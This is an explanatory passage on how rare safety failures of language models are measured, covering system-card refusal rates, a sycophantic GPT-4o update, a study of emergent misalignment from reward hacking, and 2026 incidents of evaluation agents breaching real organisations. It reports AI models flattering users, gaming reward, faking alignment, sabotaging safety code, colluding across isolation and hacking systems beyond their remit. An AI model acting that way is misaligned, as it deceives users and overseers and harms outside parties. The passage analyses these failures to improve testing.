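In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. When prompted for toxic text, InstructGPT produced more toxic outputs than GPT-3, because RLHF had made it better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

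Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, examined how the worst responses changed as they added safety data. They fine-tuned six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus between none and all of about 100,000 safety examples. With more safety data, the average safety score rose and the tail of very low-scoring responses gradually disappeared, while average helpfulness held steady. But failures must be fairly common to show up in a plot of test scores, so the result doesn't extend to harm that occurs once in a million responses. The scores also came from Meta's own safety reward model, so harmful responses that it overrated would not have appeared in the tail.

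### Rates in recent system cards

When developers release a model, they now publish a *system card*, a report on its abilities and risks. Anthropic's usual headline measure is the share of policy-breaking requests that the model answers harmlessly. In 2025, Anthropic reported 98.76% (± 0.29) for Claude Opus 4.1 and 97.27% (± 0.43) for Opus 4. If these margins are 95% intervals for independent responses, they imply about 5,500 responses per model. Even a perfect score on a test of that size would not rule out a failure rate of one in 1,800.

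The rate also applies only to requests that break the policy. If one in 1,000 real requests broke it, and these were as difficult as the test requests, Opus 4.1's failure rate of 1.24% would mean about 12 harmful responses per million requests of all kinds. Estimating the true number would require knowing how often users make such requests and how they make them.

Newer models haven't steadily improved on this measure. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 99.78% in late 2025. According to *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the appendix to Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model scored 97.84%, about 1.4 points below Opus 4.6. It therefore answered roughly one in 46 policy-breaking requests harmfully. The test had changed by then, with a new category for illegal and controlled substances, so the figures aren't comparable with those from 2025.

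Later cards show that a model can improve in one setting and get worse in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a slightly lower harmless-response rate than for Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, the newer model handled biological weapons better than Opus 5 but surveillance and influence operations worse. As an agent without Anthropic's production safeguards, it helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

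Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. It was slightly more vulnerable than Sonnet 4.6 when testers wrote the start of its reply, a weakness that Qi and colleagues had traced to shallow safety training.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from real use and red-teaming, and made fewer needless refusals. Because OpenAI chose difficult requests, the results don't show how often these problems occur in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also acknowledges, in a note on its alignment tests, that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

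### Separating training from everything else

A system card describes a finished model, which has usually been through several kinds of training and may be protected by other safeguards. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so one can give an answer that the other would block. Preference training can't explain that difference, because it is the same for both.

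Comparing two generations of a model doesn't isolate the effect of preference training either, because developers usually also change the pretraining data, the supervised examples and the reinforcement-learning tasks. The safe-completion experiment by Yuan and colleagues came closer because its two models differed mainly in their safety training. The graded penalty led to fewer and milder failures. They reported similar benefits when they compared two released models, GPT-5 and the older o3, but those models differ in many other ways.

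*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages, from supervised fine-tuning through mathematics, coding and agent tasks to RLHF. The team put RLHF last because its reward, a judge model's assessment of open-ended answers, is the easiest to game. This stage raised the model's win rate on a chat benchmark from 83.1% to 89.1% for hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% for creative writing. None of the benchmarks in the main results measures harmful responses, so the gains don't show whether RLHF made the model safer.

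Before the RLHF stage, Chang and colleagues discard prompts that the model already solves, because it learns little from them. This filtering is one of the recipe's main techniques, but it would be risky for safety training. A safety prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts would look solved after a few samples, so the filter would remove it.

### When the training signal rewards the wrong thing

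In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, flattering users, endorsing their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

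The combined reward didn't penalise flattering answers enough. Rarity wasn't the problem, because the policy could easily produce such answers. OpenAI's pre-release tests also missed the sycophancy. Automated evaluations and user trials looked good, and none of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were good.

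### Safe in chat, unsafe as an agent

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied a failure that chat tests would have missed. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and cooperating with malicious users. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12% of the time.

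The researchers then applied RLHF safety training with ordinary chat prompts. The model behaved well on chat-like tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, in which it used tools and took actions. This fits the theory, because RLHF on chat prompts can change agentic behaviour only through generalisation.

Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied prompts in the RLHF safety training, and *inoculation prompting*. In the last of these, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, which stopped the cheating from generalising to other bad behaviour. They had deliberately taught the model about the cheats and chosen tasks that allowed them, so the study doesn't estimate how often this happens in normal development.

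### Unauthorised actions by agents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

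In that situation the harmful behaviour was common, with more than half of the agents taking part. The agents also influenced one another. The rule that n clean samples leave a rate of up to 3/n possible assumes independent failures, so it can badly mislead when one agent's discovery spreads to hundreds of others. A thousand clean runs with isolated agents would have revealed little about what happened once they could communicate.

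Anthropic disclosed similar incidents that month. Anadolu Agency reported in *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three real organisations during evaluations that Anthropic had misconfigured. Mythos 5 also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real targets, but it isn't evidence of a fault in their preference training.

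Xun and colleagues cite reports of other cases, outside cybersecurity tests, in which agents tried to hack government websites during ordinary data-retrieval tasks. A test of only openly malicious requests would not have covered these tasks, because the user had asked for nothing harmful.

The incidents changed how Anthropic assesses its models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raises the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes new tests with longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, and acknowledges that the testing still has limits. The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the card for the next Mythos model adds a test of its tendency to publish harmful content to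 public package registries. Such a test can show whether a model still behaves this way in a known situation, but developers have to find new situations by other means.
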